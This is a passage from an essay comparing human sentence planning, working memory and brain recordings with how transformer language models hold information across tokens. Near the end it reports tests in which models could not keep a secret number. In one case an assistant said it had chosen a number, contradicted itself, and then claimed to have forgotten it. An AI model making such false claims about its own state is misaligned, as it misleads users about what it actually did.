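Merrill Garrett analysed a large collection of slips in 1975, paying particular attention to exchanges, in which two words or sounds swap places. Someone who says "this spring has a seat in it" instead of "this seat has a spring in it" has said "spring" several words too early. Words that swap often come from different phrases and are usually of the same grammatical kind, so nouns swap with nouns. Sounds that swap, as in "blushing crow" for "crushing blow", usually come from words close together. Garrett concluded that speakers choose words and give them grammatical roles over a fairly long stretch, and work out the sounds over a shorter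 one.

The slips are evidence that speakers don't plan purely word by word, at least in the sentences where they occurred. They don't show how often people plan so far ahead, because a speaker who has several words ready at once may be more likely to mix them up.

Eye movements offer evidence about how people produce fluent sentences. Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the Eyes Say About Speaking*, tracked people's eyes as they described simple events in pictures, while others looked at the pictures only to understand what was happening. At first, the two groups moved their eyes in similar ways. Griffin and Bock inferred that speakers quickly take in the event and use that understanding to choose the subject of their sentence, rather than starting with whatever catches the eye. After that, speakers began looking at each item less than a second before naming it.

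So the speakers seem to have grasped who was doing what to whom, then found the words one or two at a time. Griffin and Bock saw this as support for Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, who thought that a sentence begins as a whole idea that the speaker then breaks into parts. The finding fits LeCun's view of the message quite well and, if one looks only at the words, the popular description of a language model too.

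Where people look can show what they are trying to name, but it is an imperfect guide to which word they have ready. In *The Eyes Are Right When the Mouth Is Wrong*, speakers who began to call an axe a "hammer", and then corrected themselves, had looked at the axe much as other speakers did before naming it correctly.

In the most direct test, Ferreira and Swets (2002, *How Incremental Is Language Production?*) showed students sums such as 21 + 22 and had them answer aloud. One group gave only the number, another said "Forty-three is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-three". The third group could have saved time by starting on "The answer is" immediately and doing the sum while saying it.

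On sums that needed no carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds on average to start speaking. A harder tens column delayed them by about 200 milliseconds and a harder ones column by about 270, whichever wording they used. Once they had started, the difficulty of the sum had little effect on how long they took to speak. They had apparently worked out the whole answer before speaking, even when they would say it last. They had a reason to do this, because the sum disappeared from the screen as soon as they spoke.

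In a second experiment, the sum stayed on the screen and a shrinking bar put the students under time pressure. If they hadn't started to speak when the bar ran out, after two to four seconds, the computer beeped loudly. They all had to answer in the form "The answer is forty-three".

The students now started after about 0.63 seconds on the same sort of sums, and they were still right 96% of the time. They did some of the work while talking. Saying "The answer is" took them about 0.75 seconds, compared with about 0.46 in the first experiment, and it took longer when the sum was harder. They rarely said "um". Of the 21 hesitations in nearly 2,700 answers, 19 came straight after "is", where a student who hadn't finished the sum couldn't continue without the answer.

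Even under this pressure, the students started speaking about 26 milliseconds later when the ones column was hard, although they said the ones digit last. The effect is small, but it means they had begun working on the end of the sentence before they spoke. They probably could not have started speaking much sooner, since people take about 600 milliseconds just to read a single word aloud from a screen.

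Ferreira and Swets concluded that planning word by word is a strategy speakers can adopt when they need to, rather than a fixed property of speech. It was also more efficient, since the hurried students took about a second less from seeing the sum to finishing the sentence, with no loss of accuracy. People who weren't hurried still preferred to plan first, perhaps because planning while speaking is tiring.

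When the hurried students started to speak, they knew that they were going to report a number and knew the form of the sentence, but they did not yet have the number. This is close to Kleist's account of starting with an obscure idea and finding the rest while speaking. The unhurried students behaved as LeCun says people do. Both patterns came from the same kind of speaker doing the same kind of sum, so neither is the only way people talk.

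Ferreira and Swets discuss other experiments that help explain why researchers disagree. Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri asked Dutch speakers to answer questions in full sentences as quickly as possible. How soon the speakers started depended only on the complexity of the first word, including any short word pronounced as part of it. When they had time to prepare, the complexity of the whole utterance mattered.

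Antje Meyer played people a distracting word as they were about to describe a picture in a sentence with two nouns. A distractor related in meaning to either noun slowed them down, but one that sounded similar had an effect only when it resembled the first noun. Like Garrett's slips, this suggests that people choose words further ahead than they prepare the sounds.

The message itself, and not just the choice of words, may be unfinished when speech begins. *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation* describes two possibilities. Fluent speech may require all the information to be ready beforehand, or speakers may be able to keep preparing and revising the message as they talk. The hurried arithmetic students support the second possibility, since they filled in a missing part of the message and hardly ever stumbled. But their task was easier than most conversations in one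 respect, because they could predictably start with the same three words over a hundred times.

### Brain recordings before the words

Brain recordings can show some of this preparation directly. The most detailed are in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (2024), for which Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues recorded 272 neurons in five patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients spoke 4,263 words. For 47% of the neurons, firing in the half second before a word depended on which sounds the word contained.

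A computer program could predict features of the upcoming word from the activity of all the neurons. It best predicted whether the word had a prefix or suffix about 400 milliseconds before the word began, its speech sounds about 200 milliseconds before, and its syllables about 70 milliseconds before. This is roughly the order in Levelt's model, in which speakers retrieve the parts of a word, then its sounds, and then group the sounds into syllables.

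Khanna and colleagues repeated the analysis without words that followed another word containing the same sound, and the program still did well. This makes it less likely that the neurons were still responding to the previous word. They also found that mostly different neurons responded to speech sounds when the patients were listening. The activity they recorded looks like preparation of sounds. They did not test how the patients chose meanings or put words in order.

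*Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) examines how far ahead such preparation goes. The two participants had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and had electrodes in brain areas that control speech. They heard a nonsense word such as "KahNahSH", waited for a signal and then tried to say it. Before the signal, activity in some areas contained information about all three consonants.

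The researchers then used three real words, "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly", in every order. During the wait, 23 of 128 electrodes responded differently depending on the first word, but only four did so for the second word and none for the third. In another test, one participant prepared the same string of syllables either as one long word or as two short ones. When the string was two words, the activity contained less information about the syllables in the second half of the string. These brain areas seem to prepare about one word at a time, whatever its length.

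The participants had just heard all three words and could go on to say them, so the later words must have been somewhere in the brain. Krasa and colleagues suggest that other areas prepare longer stretches of speech. A scientist who looked only at the recordings from these electrodes would think that people plan one word at a time, just as an observer who looks only at a model's output sees one token at a time.

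Morgan and colleagues did find brain activity for a later word while patients were saying an earlier one. Ten patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain named six cartoon characters, including a chicken and Dracula. The researchers trained a program to recognize the pattern of activity for each name, then used it to search for these patterns while the patients described scenes in full sentences. In active sentences such as "The chicken poked Dracula", the patterns appeared in the order the patients said the names.

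Passive sentences such as "Dracula was poked by the chicken" gave a different result. Both patterns were present throughout the sentence, each mainly in one of two neighbouring parts of the frontal lobe. The patients described the same kinds of scene in both cases, so seeing two characters doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the less usual order of a passive forces speakers to keep both characters in mind, while an active sentence lets them deal with one at a time. The study used six names and one simple type of scene, so it is hard to know how far this extends to the sentences people make up for themselves.

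The most ambitious recordings of brain activity during the production of whole sentences are of people typing. Typing avoids the mouth movements of speech, which disturb measurements made from outside the head. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 skilled typists with magnetic or electrical sensors. The typists read a sentence of five to eight words, held it in mind for a second and a half, and typed it without seeing the letters appear.

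Zhang and colleagues looked for four kinds of information in the signals: the context of a word, the word itself, its syllables and its letters, each described by a list of numbers. Before the typist began a word, information about its context rose first, followed by information about the word, then the syllable, then the letter. After the typist finished the word, the four faded in the opposite order. They overlapped a great deal. A word took about 0.8 seconds to type, but the researchers could detect it from about 1.5 seconds before typing began until 1.4 seconds after it ended, and at times they could detect five successive letters at once.

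To keep these overlapping items apart, the brain seems to move each one through a series of different activity patterns. A program trained to recognize letters from brain activity at one moment worked for only about 280 milliseconds, although letters were detectable for over a second. A program for context worked for about 780 milliseconds, so the brain holds context in a more stable form than letters.

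The order from context to letter does not necessarily show a thought turning into words, although the paper's title encourages that reading. First, the typists had memorized the sentences rather than composed them, so the recordings show how people produce sentences that somebody else wrote. Second, Zhang and colleagues took their description of context from GPT-2, an early language model, after it had processed the sentence up to and including the word in question. Most of that context is words the person has already typed. Traces of those words in the brain would make context detectable early, even if the person had no advance idea of the sentence's meaning.

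*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem for studies of listening. Neighbouring words share information, so brain activity that reflects only the word just heard can appear to predict the next one. This overlap could also inflate the early signals for words in the typing study. It matters less for the results on letters just before a key press, because preparing finger movements is an obvious source of those signals.

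In all four studies, the experimenters largely determined what people would say or type, so we can learn a lot from the recordings about how a message becomes words but very little about where messages come from.

### Thinking without language

If thoughts don't depend on words, people who have lost most of their language should still be able to think. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men had great trouble with sentences in which only the grammar shows who did what to whom, such as "The boy chased the girl". But they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters and work out expressions with brackets, even though these tasks seem to call for something like grammar.

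This is strong evidence about arithmetic in adults who already know it, but weaker evidence about how they learned it, because the men had learned arithmetic when their language was intact. They also worked with written digits, which are symbols, although not words.

In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded from findings of this kind that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thinking doesn't require it. They cited people with severe aphasia who can reason about causes, solve logic problems and work out what somebody else is thinking. They also cited brain scans of healthy people, in which the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when the same people do sums or logic puzzles.

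The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks this underrates language. As evidence, he argues in *Language and Thought* (2024) that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He attributes their success to how much language leaves out. A 30-second video of very low quality takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and *War and Peace* about 3. A system that learns from text gets far more of the facts people care about from the same amount of data than one that learns from video, and it has far fewer possible continuations to choose between.

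Rothschild accepts that we don't yet know how far language shapes human abilities. His argument seems to me strongest as a claim about learning. The aphasia cases are little evidence against that claim, because a person could need language to become good at reasoning and afterwards reason without it.

 A system that learned from text might likewise do its reasoning in some other form.

The psychologist Dan Slobin raised a different objection in the 1990s. He was interested in the thinking people do as they prepare to speak, which he called "thinking for speaking", more than in whether thought in general needs language. Languages differ in what a speaker has to mention. A Turkish speaker describing a past event has to choose a verb ending that shows whether he saw the event or only heard about or inferred it. An English speaker can leave this out and may never consider it. Slobin compared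 how children and adults told the same picture story in several languages, and found that they tended to pick out the details their own language made easy or necessary to express.

This complicates LeCun's example of the bilingual mathematician. The mathematics may well be the same in French and Russian, but a Russian speaker usually has to choose a verb form that presents an action either as completed or as ongoing or repeated. The message that goes into the first stage of Levelt's model must therefore contain details chosen for a particular language. A thought can exist before the words and still be partly shaped to suit them.

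In 2008, Anna Papafragou and colleagues tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers who watched short animations of people and objects in motion. English verbs tend to express how something moves, as "skate" does, while Greek verbs more often express where it goes. When viewers were preparing to describe a scene, they looked early at the part their language would express in the verb. When they only had to watch and remember, the two groups at first looked at much the same things. These results support Slobin's fairly modest claim and count against the stronger idea that people always see events through their language.

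### What people say their thinking is like

People give poor answers to the general question of whether they think in words. Someone who says "I always think in words" is summarizing thousands of moments, most of which they didn't notice.

Russell Hurlburt asks people about single moments of their experience. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random during the day. They write down what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within about a day. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, thirty students reported inner speech in about 26% of the samples and mental images in about 34%.

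In about 22% of the samples, the students reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words or images. For instance, a person might wonder whether a friend will arrive in his car or his truck, without saying anything inwardly or picturing either vehicle. A sample could fall into more than one category. Some students reported no inner speech, while others reported it in most of their samples.

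If these reports are right, wordless thought and thought in words are both common. LeCun and people who insist they think in sentences could both be describing themselves accurately.

Some details of the students' reports may be wrong. A student might have had a few faint words in mind and forgotten them by the time he picked up a pencil. Hurlburt trains his interviewers not to suggest answers, but the students still learn his categories as the interviews go on, and nobody can check a report against the experience itself. People are often wrong about why they made a choice. Reporting that a sentence was going through one's head a second ago is easier and probably more reliable, but people can still get it wrong.

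Researchers can test such reports by checking whether they predict how people perform on tasks. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) used a questionnaire to find adults with a great deal of inner speech and adults with very little, and gave 93 of them a series of tasks. Those with little inner speech remembered fewer words from short lists and were worse at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, which is hard to do without sounding out the names in one's head. The groups did about equally well at switching between tasks.

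So the questionnaire answers reflect a real difference between people, but they don't establish that anyone's inner life is exactly as that person describes it. Poorer memory for words might also lead people to use less inner speech, rather than result from using less. The results are still informative, because people who reported less inner speech did worse where the sounds of words were useful, but not on every task.

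It is also unclear what we can learn from inner speech about whether thoughts come before words. To say "I should buy milk" silently, a person presumably has to choose the words and find at least some of their sounds, much as in speaking aloud. On Levelt's account, the person would already have a message before forming the silent sentence, while on Dennett's, they may discover the message by hearing the sentence in their head. People prompted by a beeper can report the sentence, but this method is too slow to capture whatever happened in the few hundred milliseconds before it.

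## How a brain keeps a thought going

A speaker who knows how a sentence will end has to keep the ending in mind while saying the beginning. The typists in the previous section kept a whole sentence in mind for a second and a half before they touched a key. Psychologists call this ability working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate a little information for a few seconds. Recent recordings suggest that neurons hold an item in working memory by firing on and off, and that short-lived changes in the connections between neurons may help to preserve the item during the pauses. For decades, most neuroscientists thought the firing was continuous, which would make a human thought an unbroken activity of a kind that a transformer doesn't have between forward passes.

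### Neurons that fire through a delay

In 1989, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic published the classic experiment. A monkey stared at a spot in the middle of a screen while a small square flashed for half a second at one of eight places around it. The monkey had to keep staring at the spot for a few more seconds until the spot vanished, then look where the square had been.

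Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, changed their firing during the delay, when nothing on the screen showed where the square had been. Of 87 such neurons, about four in five responded differently depending on the square's location. A typical neuron fired fast throughout the delay if the square had appeared in, for example, the upper left, but not if it had appeared elsewhere. When the monkey later looked in the wrong place, the firing had often been weak or had stopped early.

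A monkey could do this task without remembering the square, by preparing to move its eyes and then waiting. The review *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats* describes an earlier test of this possibility, in which monkeys had to respond in a different direction from the cue. The activity of about 70% of the selective neurons depended on the direction of the cue, and that of 30% on the direction of the response, so most seemed to hold what the monkey had seen.

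The usual explanation for the firing is that neurons that prefer the same location excite one another and inhibit the rest, so a group activated by the square can keep firing after the square disappears. This loop is a simple form of recurrence, which Vaswani and colleagues left out of the transformer.

### A trace in the connections

In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that a memory could survive without the loop. When a neuron fires, calcium enters the terminals through which it signals to other neurons. For a second or so afterwards, the leftover calcium makes those terminals release more of their chemical messenger with each new spike. Neurons that have just fired together therefore stay better connected for a while, even if they have gone quiet. If $u$ is the fraction of the available messenger that a spike releases, then after the firing stops

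$$u(t) = U + (u_0 - U)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $U$ is the resting level of $u$, $u_0$ is its level when the firing stops, and $\tau$ sets how fast the boost fades. In the simulations $\tau$ was 1.5 seconds, which leaves about half of the boost after one second and 14% after three.

The network therefore has to refresh the trace every so often, and it can do so with an input that carries no information about the memory. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* explains that an input that goes equally to every neuron will produce a response specific to the memory, because it passes through connections that the memory has altered. The resulting burst retrieves the item and renews the boost. Such a memory would also save energy, since spikes use a lot of it.

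Nathan Rose and colleagues tried something like this on people in 2016. Their volunteers held two items in mind, such as a face and a word, and a cue showed which one would be tested first. A computer program that looked for each item in the volunteers' brain activity soon found only the cued one. The other seemed to have gone, although the volunteers could still remember it if a second cue pointed to it. When the researchers applied a single magnetic pulse to the scalp, the program could briefly detect the uncued item again. After the second cue, when volunteers knew they would never need the uncued item, a pulse no longer made it detectable.

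We would expect this result if the unattended item was stored in the connections between neurons. But sensors outside the head can't pick up weak or scattered firing, so the item may have stayed active at a level the program missed, and the pulse may have strengthened that faint signal. The experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

### Steady firing or bursts

Two groups debated this in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2018. Mikael Lundqvist, Pawel Herman and Earl Miller accepted that neurons are active during delays but doubted that the activity is persistent. Researchers had usually recorded a few neurons at a time and averaged over many trials, which can make bursts look steady. If a neuron fires in short bursts that fill a third of the delay, at different moments on each trial, its average over a hundred trials will be a nearly flat line at a third of the burst rate. On single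 trials, Lundqvist and colleagues saw brief bursts separated by gaps, and they thought synapses held the memory during the gaps.

Christos Constantinidis and six colleagues, including Funahashi, defended persistent firing. They pointed out that it predicts behaviour in some detail. When the activity drifts towards neurons that prefer a neighbouring location, the monkey's eyes tend to land slightly off in the same direction. They also argued that no single neuron needs to fire throughout, as long as others fire when it pauses.

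To settle that last point, researchers needed to record many neurons at once. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, did so in three monkeys, using probes that picked up about 330 neurons or small clusters of neurons per session. The task was much like Funahashi's, with a delay of about one and a half seconds. At each moment of each trial, a program used the firing to classify the cue's location as either the true one or the opposite one.

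Averaged over trials, the program did better than chance throughout the delay, but on single trials its confidence repeatedly dropped. Stretches in which the firing revealed the location ("On" states) lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and stretches in which it didn't ("Off" states) lasted 146. During Off states, the cue's location explained only 0.7% of the variation in the neurons' firing rates, compared with 8.2% during On states, and the rates returned to their level before the cue. So the neurons in that patch of cortex lapsed together, rather than some signaling the location while others paused.

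Panichello and colleagues then looked for the memory in the connections between neurons. They counted two neurons as connected if one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other. Which pairs were connected depended on the location the monkey was remembering, and this was clear during Off states, when firing rates carried almost no information. Pairs in which both neurons had responded to a cue when it appeared, and which were connected while the monkey remembered it, were 2.5 times as common as expected by chance.

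This fits the synaptic account well, but coordinated timing is only indirect evidence about synapses, because two neurons can also fire in sequence when a third drives both. The usual name for this kind of memory, "activity-silent", is an exaggeration, since the neurons in an Off state were still firing at their ordinary background rate. Without that firing, there would have been no timing to measure.

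Constantinidis's laboratory has since made similar recordings in two other monkeys. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, found that the total firing at a recording site could stay elevated for a whole trial. In one example, it was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive slices of a three-second delay. This happened only when the monkey was remembering a location the site preferred. For another location, firing at the same site was above its earlier level in only one of the 60 slices, so a researcher who looked only at that location might have concluded that there was no persistent firing.

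They also looked for shared silences by measuring the longest gaps between spikes in groups of neurons with the same preferred location. If the neurons fell silent together, these gaps would be longer than in an artificial group assembled from different trials. The gaps were not longer, and the spikes were spread more evenly than chance would predict, as if the neurons were firing in turn.

Yet when Mozumder and colleagues used a program to estimate the remembered location from moment to moment, they found Off states too, in which the neurons' preference for particular locations weakened by about 78%. In a second set of recordings, the team recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex, further back, at the same time. When the prefrontal neurons lapsed, the parietal neurons' preferences weakened by only 30%, and when the parietal neurons lapsed, the prefrontal neurons' preferences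 weakened by 12%. One area often seems to keep the location while the other loses it.

The two sides are closer than they were in 2018. Both now report that the information in the firing rises and falls within a single trial, and Mozumder and colleagues accept that synaptic changes may help carry a memory through the lapses. They still think activity somewhere in the wider network maintains it throughout. Panichello and colleagues can't rule that out because they recorded one patch of cortex at a time, and nobody has recorded the whole network.

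It is also unclear how far these results apply to anything as rich as a thought. The monkeys remembered one location for a few seconds. Human neurons can also behave differently. In *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,269 neurons while patients kept a tone in mind. Most of the neurons that changed their firing during the wait fired less than before. Some of the persistent firing in monkeys may reflect attention to the item rather than storage of it, as *Stable and Dynamic Coding* suggests. A 2026 study of human brain rhythms draws the same distinction in its title, *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*.

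Mozumder and colleagues note the argument that manipulating information takes spikes, because calcium inside a synapse can't affect anything until a new spike arrives. By this argument, a person could perhaps hold a phone number in mind without spikes, but not add up its digits.

### Is this like a key-value cache?

A trace that stays in the connections until something reads it does sound like the key-value cache, which keeps results from earlier tokens for later ones to use. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, take the comparison furthest, though mostly for longer-lasting memories of facts and events. They compare such a memory to a book with an index, whose entries help a reader find the right page but don't contain what is on it. They suggest that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, similarly stores keys for finding memories, and the neocortex,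 the brain's outer sheet, stores their contents as values.

Gershman and colleagues draw part of their evidence from rats that had received shocks in one cage. The next day, the rats froze in that cage but not in a different one. A week later they froze in both, but a short visit to the original cage restored the distinction. In rats with a damaged hippocampus, the visit did not restore it. Gershman and colleagues infer that the specific memory was still in the brain, but that the rats with hippocampal damage could no longer retrieve it.

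They think most human forgetting is a similar failure to find things in memory. In experiments that Richard Shiffrin published in 1970, people studied a series of word lists and then had to recall the list before the latest one. If new words pushed old ones out of memory, people should have recalled less when the latest list was longer. Its length made no difference, but people recalled a smaller share of the words when the list they were trying to recall was longer. Words on the same list seem to have made each other harder to find.

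Separate keys could also explain why people can judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. They might be checking for a matching key without fetching the value. Attention in a transformer has no direct equivalent, because softmax makes the weights add up to one however poor the matches are. Gershman and colleagues call the links they draw "speculative", and the rat and trivia results would also fit other theories that separate retrieving a memory from storing it.

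For memory over a few seconds, a closer relative of the cache is the fast weight programmer, a type of network whose connections change as it reads. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show how near it is to a transformer. Take attention and leave out the softmax and the scaling. A query $q$ then retrieves each value $v_i$ in proportion to the match between $q$ and the key $k_i$, and the sum can be regrouped:

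$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{T} q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\, q = W q$$

The matrix $W$ has a fixed size but gives exactly the same results as the growing list of keys and values. To store a new pair, the network adds $v k^{T}$ to $W$. If the entries of $W$ are connection strengths, this strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active, as in a standard simplified model of how synapses learn. Many versions also shrink $W$ slightly at every step, which Irie and Gershman compare to the fading of synaptic changes. They point out that some synaptic changes happen within seconds, fast enough in principle for working memory.

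Without softmax, though, memories with similar keys get mixed together. Suppose a network stores the number 7 under the key (1, 0) and the number 3 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) should return 7, but it also matches the second key with a score of 0.6, so the matrix returns 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 8.8. With softmax, a model can separate the two memories by making its queries longer. If they are ten times longer, the scores are 10 and 6, the weights are about 98% and 2%, and the result is about 6.9.

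The brain and the cache differ mainly in how they store items. The cache gives every token its own entry, keeps that entry unchanged, and grows with the text. A brain has to store each new item in much the same synapses as the last one, and the traces interfere and fade. Irie and Gershman report that transformers still outperform fast weight programmers by a large margin on tasks that require precise retrieval.

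One advantage of a fixed-size store is that new information can replace old. One version of the fast weight programmer looks up the value already stored under a key, subtracts it and writes the new value in its place. Such a network can overwrite an out-of-date score in a game, which a transformer's cache can't do. Software can rebuild the cache from the text, whereas nobody could restore a person's synapses from a transcript of what they had heard.

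### What people keep of what they hear

If a brain can't give every word its own entry, it has to keep some information and lose the rest. Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 that it mostly keeps the meaning. She played people recorded passages, one containing the sentence "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist," then asked whether a later test sentence was identical to one in the passage. Sometimes the test sentence had the same meaning in a different form, such as "He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it," and sometimes the meaning had changed, so that Galileo was sending the letter.

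People who heard the test sentence right after the original noticed changes of both form and meaning. When the test sentence came after another 80 syllables of the passage, or roughly half a minute, people were close to guessing about changes of form but still caught most changes of meaning. A transformer with the passage in its context window can usually quote the original sentence exactly.

In 2016, Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued that listeners must process speech immediately or lose it, a constraint they call the "now-or-never bottleneck". Speech delivers some 10 to 15 sounds a second, the ear's record of a sound fades in about a tenth of a second, and people can hold only a handful of separate items in memory, so whatever a listener doesn't process at once is lost under what comes next. Christiansen and Chater propose that listeners compress speech as they hear it, turning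 sounds into words, words into phrases and phrases into meaning, and discard the details at each level.

"Now or never" is a little too strict. In 1991, Cynthia Connine and colleagues played people a word that could have been "dent" or "tent", followed by a phrase such as "in the fender" or "in the forest". When the phrase came within about three syllables, it influenced which word people reported. So listeners must have kept some uncertainty about the sound for about a second. People also remember wording for much longer when it matters to them, as with a joke or an insult.

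The compression also seems to show up in brain activity. In 2025, Refael Tikochinski and colleagues used a language model's internal vectors to try to predict brain scans of 219 people listening to stories. Giving the model more of the preceding story improved the predictions only up to a few dozen words. They then built a version that combined the most recent words with a running summary of everything earlier. This version predicted the scans better in the brain areas that respond to a story's longer-term content.

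Other findings support this. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, GPT-2's predictions of the next word in a story correlated with people's predictions at 0.46 with two words of context and at 0.79 with about 100. Adding more context brought no further improvement. In *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, lengthening the context at first improved predictions of brain activity during conversation, then made them worse.

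In *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) predicted the brain activity of four people watching films. Their predictions kept improving as they lengthened the clips they gave a model from 3 seconds to 24. This may still fit the findings of Tikochinski and colleagues, because 24 seconds of ordinary speech is only about 60 words, within or close to the range where more text helped them too. Predictions were best with clips of 3 to 6 seconds for areas involved in early stages of language, and with longer clips for areas that combine information over longer periods.

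Tikochinski's result is good evidence that brain activity during a story looks more like a running summary than a complete record, but it is weaker evidence about mechanism. The method measures how well a simple formula can turn a model's vectors into brain signals, and a summary may help because it puts the plot in a form that such a formula can use. GPT-2 and its relatives also made poor use of distant text, so the levelling off may partly reflect the models' weaknesses.

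*Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* bears on how often people revise the summary. It compares the brain activity of 34 people listening to an hour-long story with two recurrent networks. One network updated its state at every word, and the other could keep its slower levels unchanged until an event in the story ended. The second network matched the brain activity better. The state that Mozer and colleagues wrote as $s_t$ is therefore a reasonable description of the human half of the contrast, though parts of it may stay unchanged for many words.

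### What happens in a pause

A transformer does nothing between forward passes, but a brain stays active during pauses. Some of the best evidence that this activity is useful comes from rats. In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson recorded neurons in the hippocampus of rats running along a track. Each neuron fired at a particular place. When a rat stopped at the end, the same neurons fired again in reverse order, replaying the whole run in a fraction of a second. In 2012, while rats were learning a maze, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used stimulation to interrupt the bursts of activity in which such replays occur. These rats learned one part of the task more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other moments.

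The relevant research on people is about incubation, which means putting a problem aside and coming back to it. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 studies, some of which had found a benefit and some not. The average benefit was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the median person who took a break did better than about 62% of those who worked straight through. Breaks helped most with open-ended tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick, and less with word puzzles and visual puzzles that have one right answer. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand.

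People may do better after a break because they thought about the problem without mentioning it, came back less tired, or happened to see a clue, so the average benefit doesn't establish that the brain kept working on the problem unconsciously. Sio and Ormerod found that an easy task during the break helped more than either a hard task or no task. That counts somewhat against the first two explanations, since people with no task had the best chance to think about the problem or rest. The result would fit unconscious work that a hard task disrupts, but then having no task should have helped at least as much as an easy one.

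Another explanation is that breaks help people forget. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave some people misleading hints with word puzzles. A break helped mainly those people, apparently because the hints had faded by the time they tried again. If so, the break helped because memory decays, and no hidden reasoning is needed to explain it. A transformer gets no such benefit from waiting, because a bad start stays unchanged in its context unless someone deletes it.

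## Whether a model can hold an unspoken thought across tokens

Language models can hold unwritten content from one token to the next when it follows from the text, and researchers have both read and changed such content. A person can also think of a number and keep it secret while answering questions about it, but language models are bad at this. People often cite this failure as evidence that nothing lasts inside a model between tokens, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can't hold a number it chose at random and never wrote down.

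### Think of a number

In 2025, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues gave language models three tests of this kind. In the first, they told a model to think of a number, then asked whether it was, for example, 4. They repeated this in many separate conversations, covering every number in the range. Someone who has one number in mind and tells the truth will say yes to that number and no to the rest, so the rates of saying yes across all the numbers should add up to one. The models' rates did not.

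In the second test, the model had to imagine an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. As the questions went on, its answers started to contradict each other, so no object could fit them all.

The third test was a magic trick. The user tells the model to think of four whole numbers and silently follow a series of instructions. Suppose the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 1. The first instruction is to repeat them, which gives 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1, and the second is to move the first few to the end. Moving two gives 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8. The third is to insert the first three somewhere inside the other five, which leaves an 8 at each end. The ends match for any four numbers because they were in fourth and eighth place before this last step, and a list that repeats four numbers has the same number in both places.

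The person has now set aside the first 8. More moves and removals, based on a counting-out puzzle called the Josephus problem, eliminate every remaining number except the 8 at the end. If the person makes no mistakes, the last number left always matches the one they set aside.

Huang and colleagues ran the trick 150 times on each model and counted how often the two numbers matched. Among the 11 ordinary models that carried out the trick, the largest version of Llama 3.1 had the highest match rate, at 26%, and the others ranged from 0 to 13%. GPT-4.1 often refused on the grounds that it had no numbers to work with. This was true, but the researchers counted the refusals as mistakes.

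Most models did better when they wrote out their steps; DeepSeek-V3 went from 4 matches to 48. Of the models that always reason in writing before they answer, o4-mini got 36% right, o3-mini got 97% and DeepSeek-R1 got all 150. These models could write the four numbers in their hidden reasoning, so they didn't need to hold them in any other way. A model could also pass without any list by working out how the trick ends and giving the same number twice.

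The tested models are old by now, dating from May 2024 to April 2025, but the problem still turns up. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* describes five games of Bulls and Cows that its authors played in Turkish with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026, using five-digit numbers. The assistant claimed every time to have chosen a number. It contradicted itself in all five games, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turn. It also rejected a guess that was the only number still compatible with its answers. When a game ended, it sometimes claimed to have forgotten the number, and otherwise gave one that didn't fit most of its earlier answers. Mishearing a digit could explain some of the contradictions, but not why the assistant said it had forgotten.

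In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer and colleagues give two examples from Google's Gemini 3. In one, a user told the fast version to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. On the usual reading, the number would have to be below 41 and above 70. But if the model used "lower" to mean the guess was too low and "higher" to mean it was too high, any number from 61 to 69 fits all three answers, so this example is weaker than it looks.

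In the second example, the version that reasons before answering chose 42 in its hidden reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The user then guessed 42, and it said "lower" again. According to Mozer and colleagues, the number was still in the model's input. If so, the model failed to use a number it had written down, which is a different problem from failing to hold an unwritten number across tokens. They add that developers may have trained other models to avoid this mistake.

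### What the failures establish

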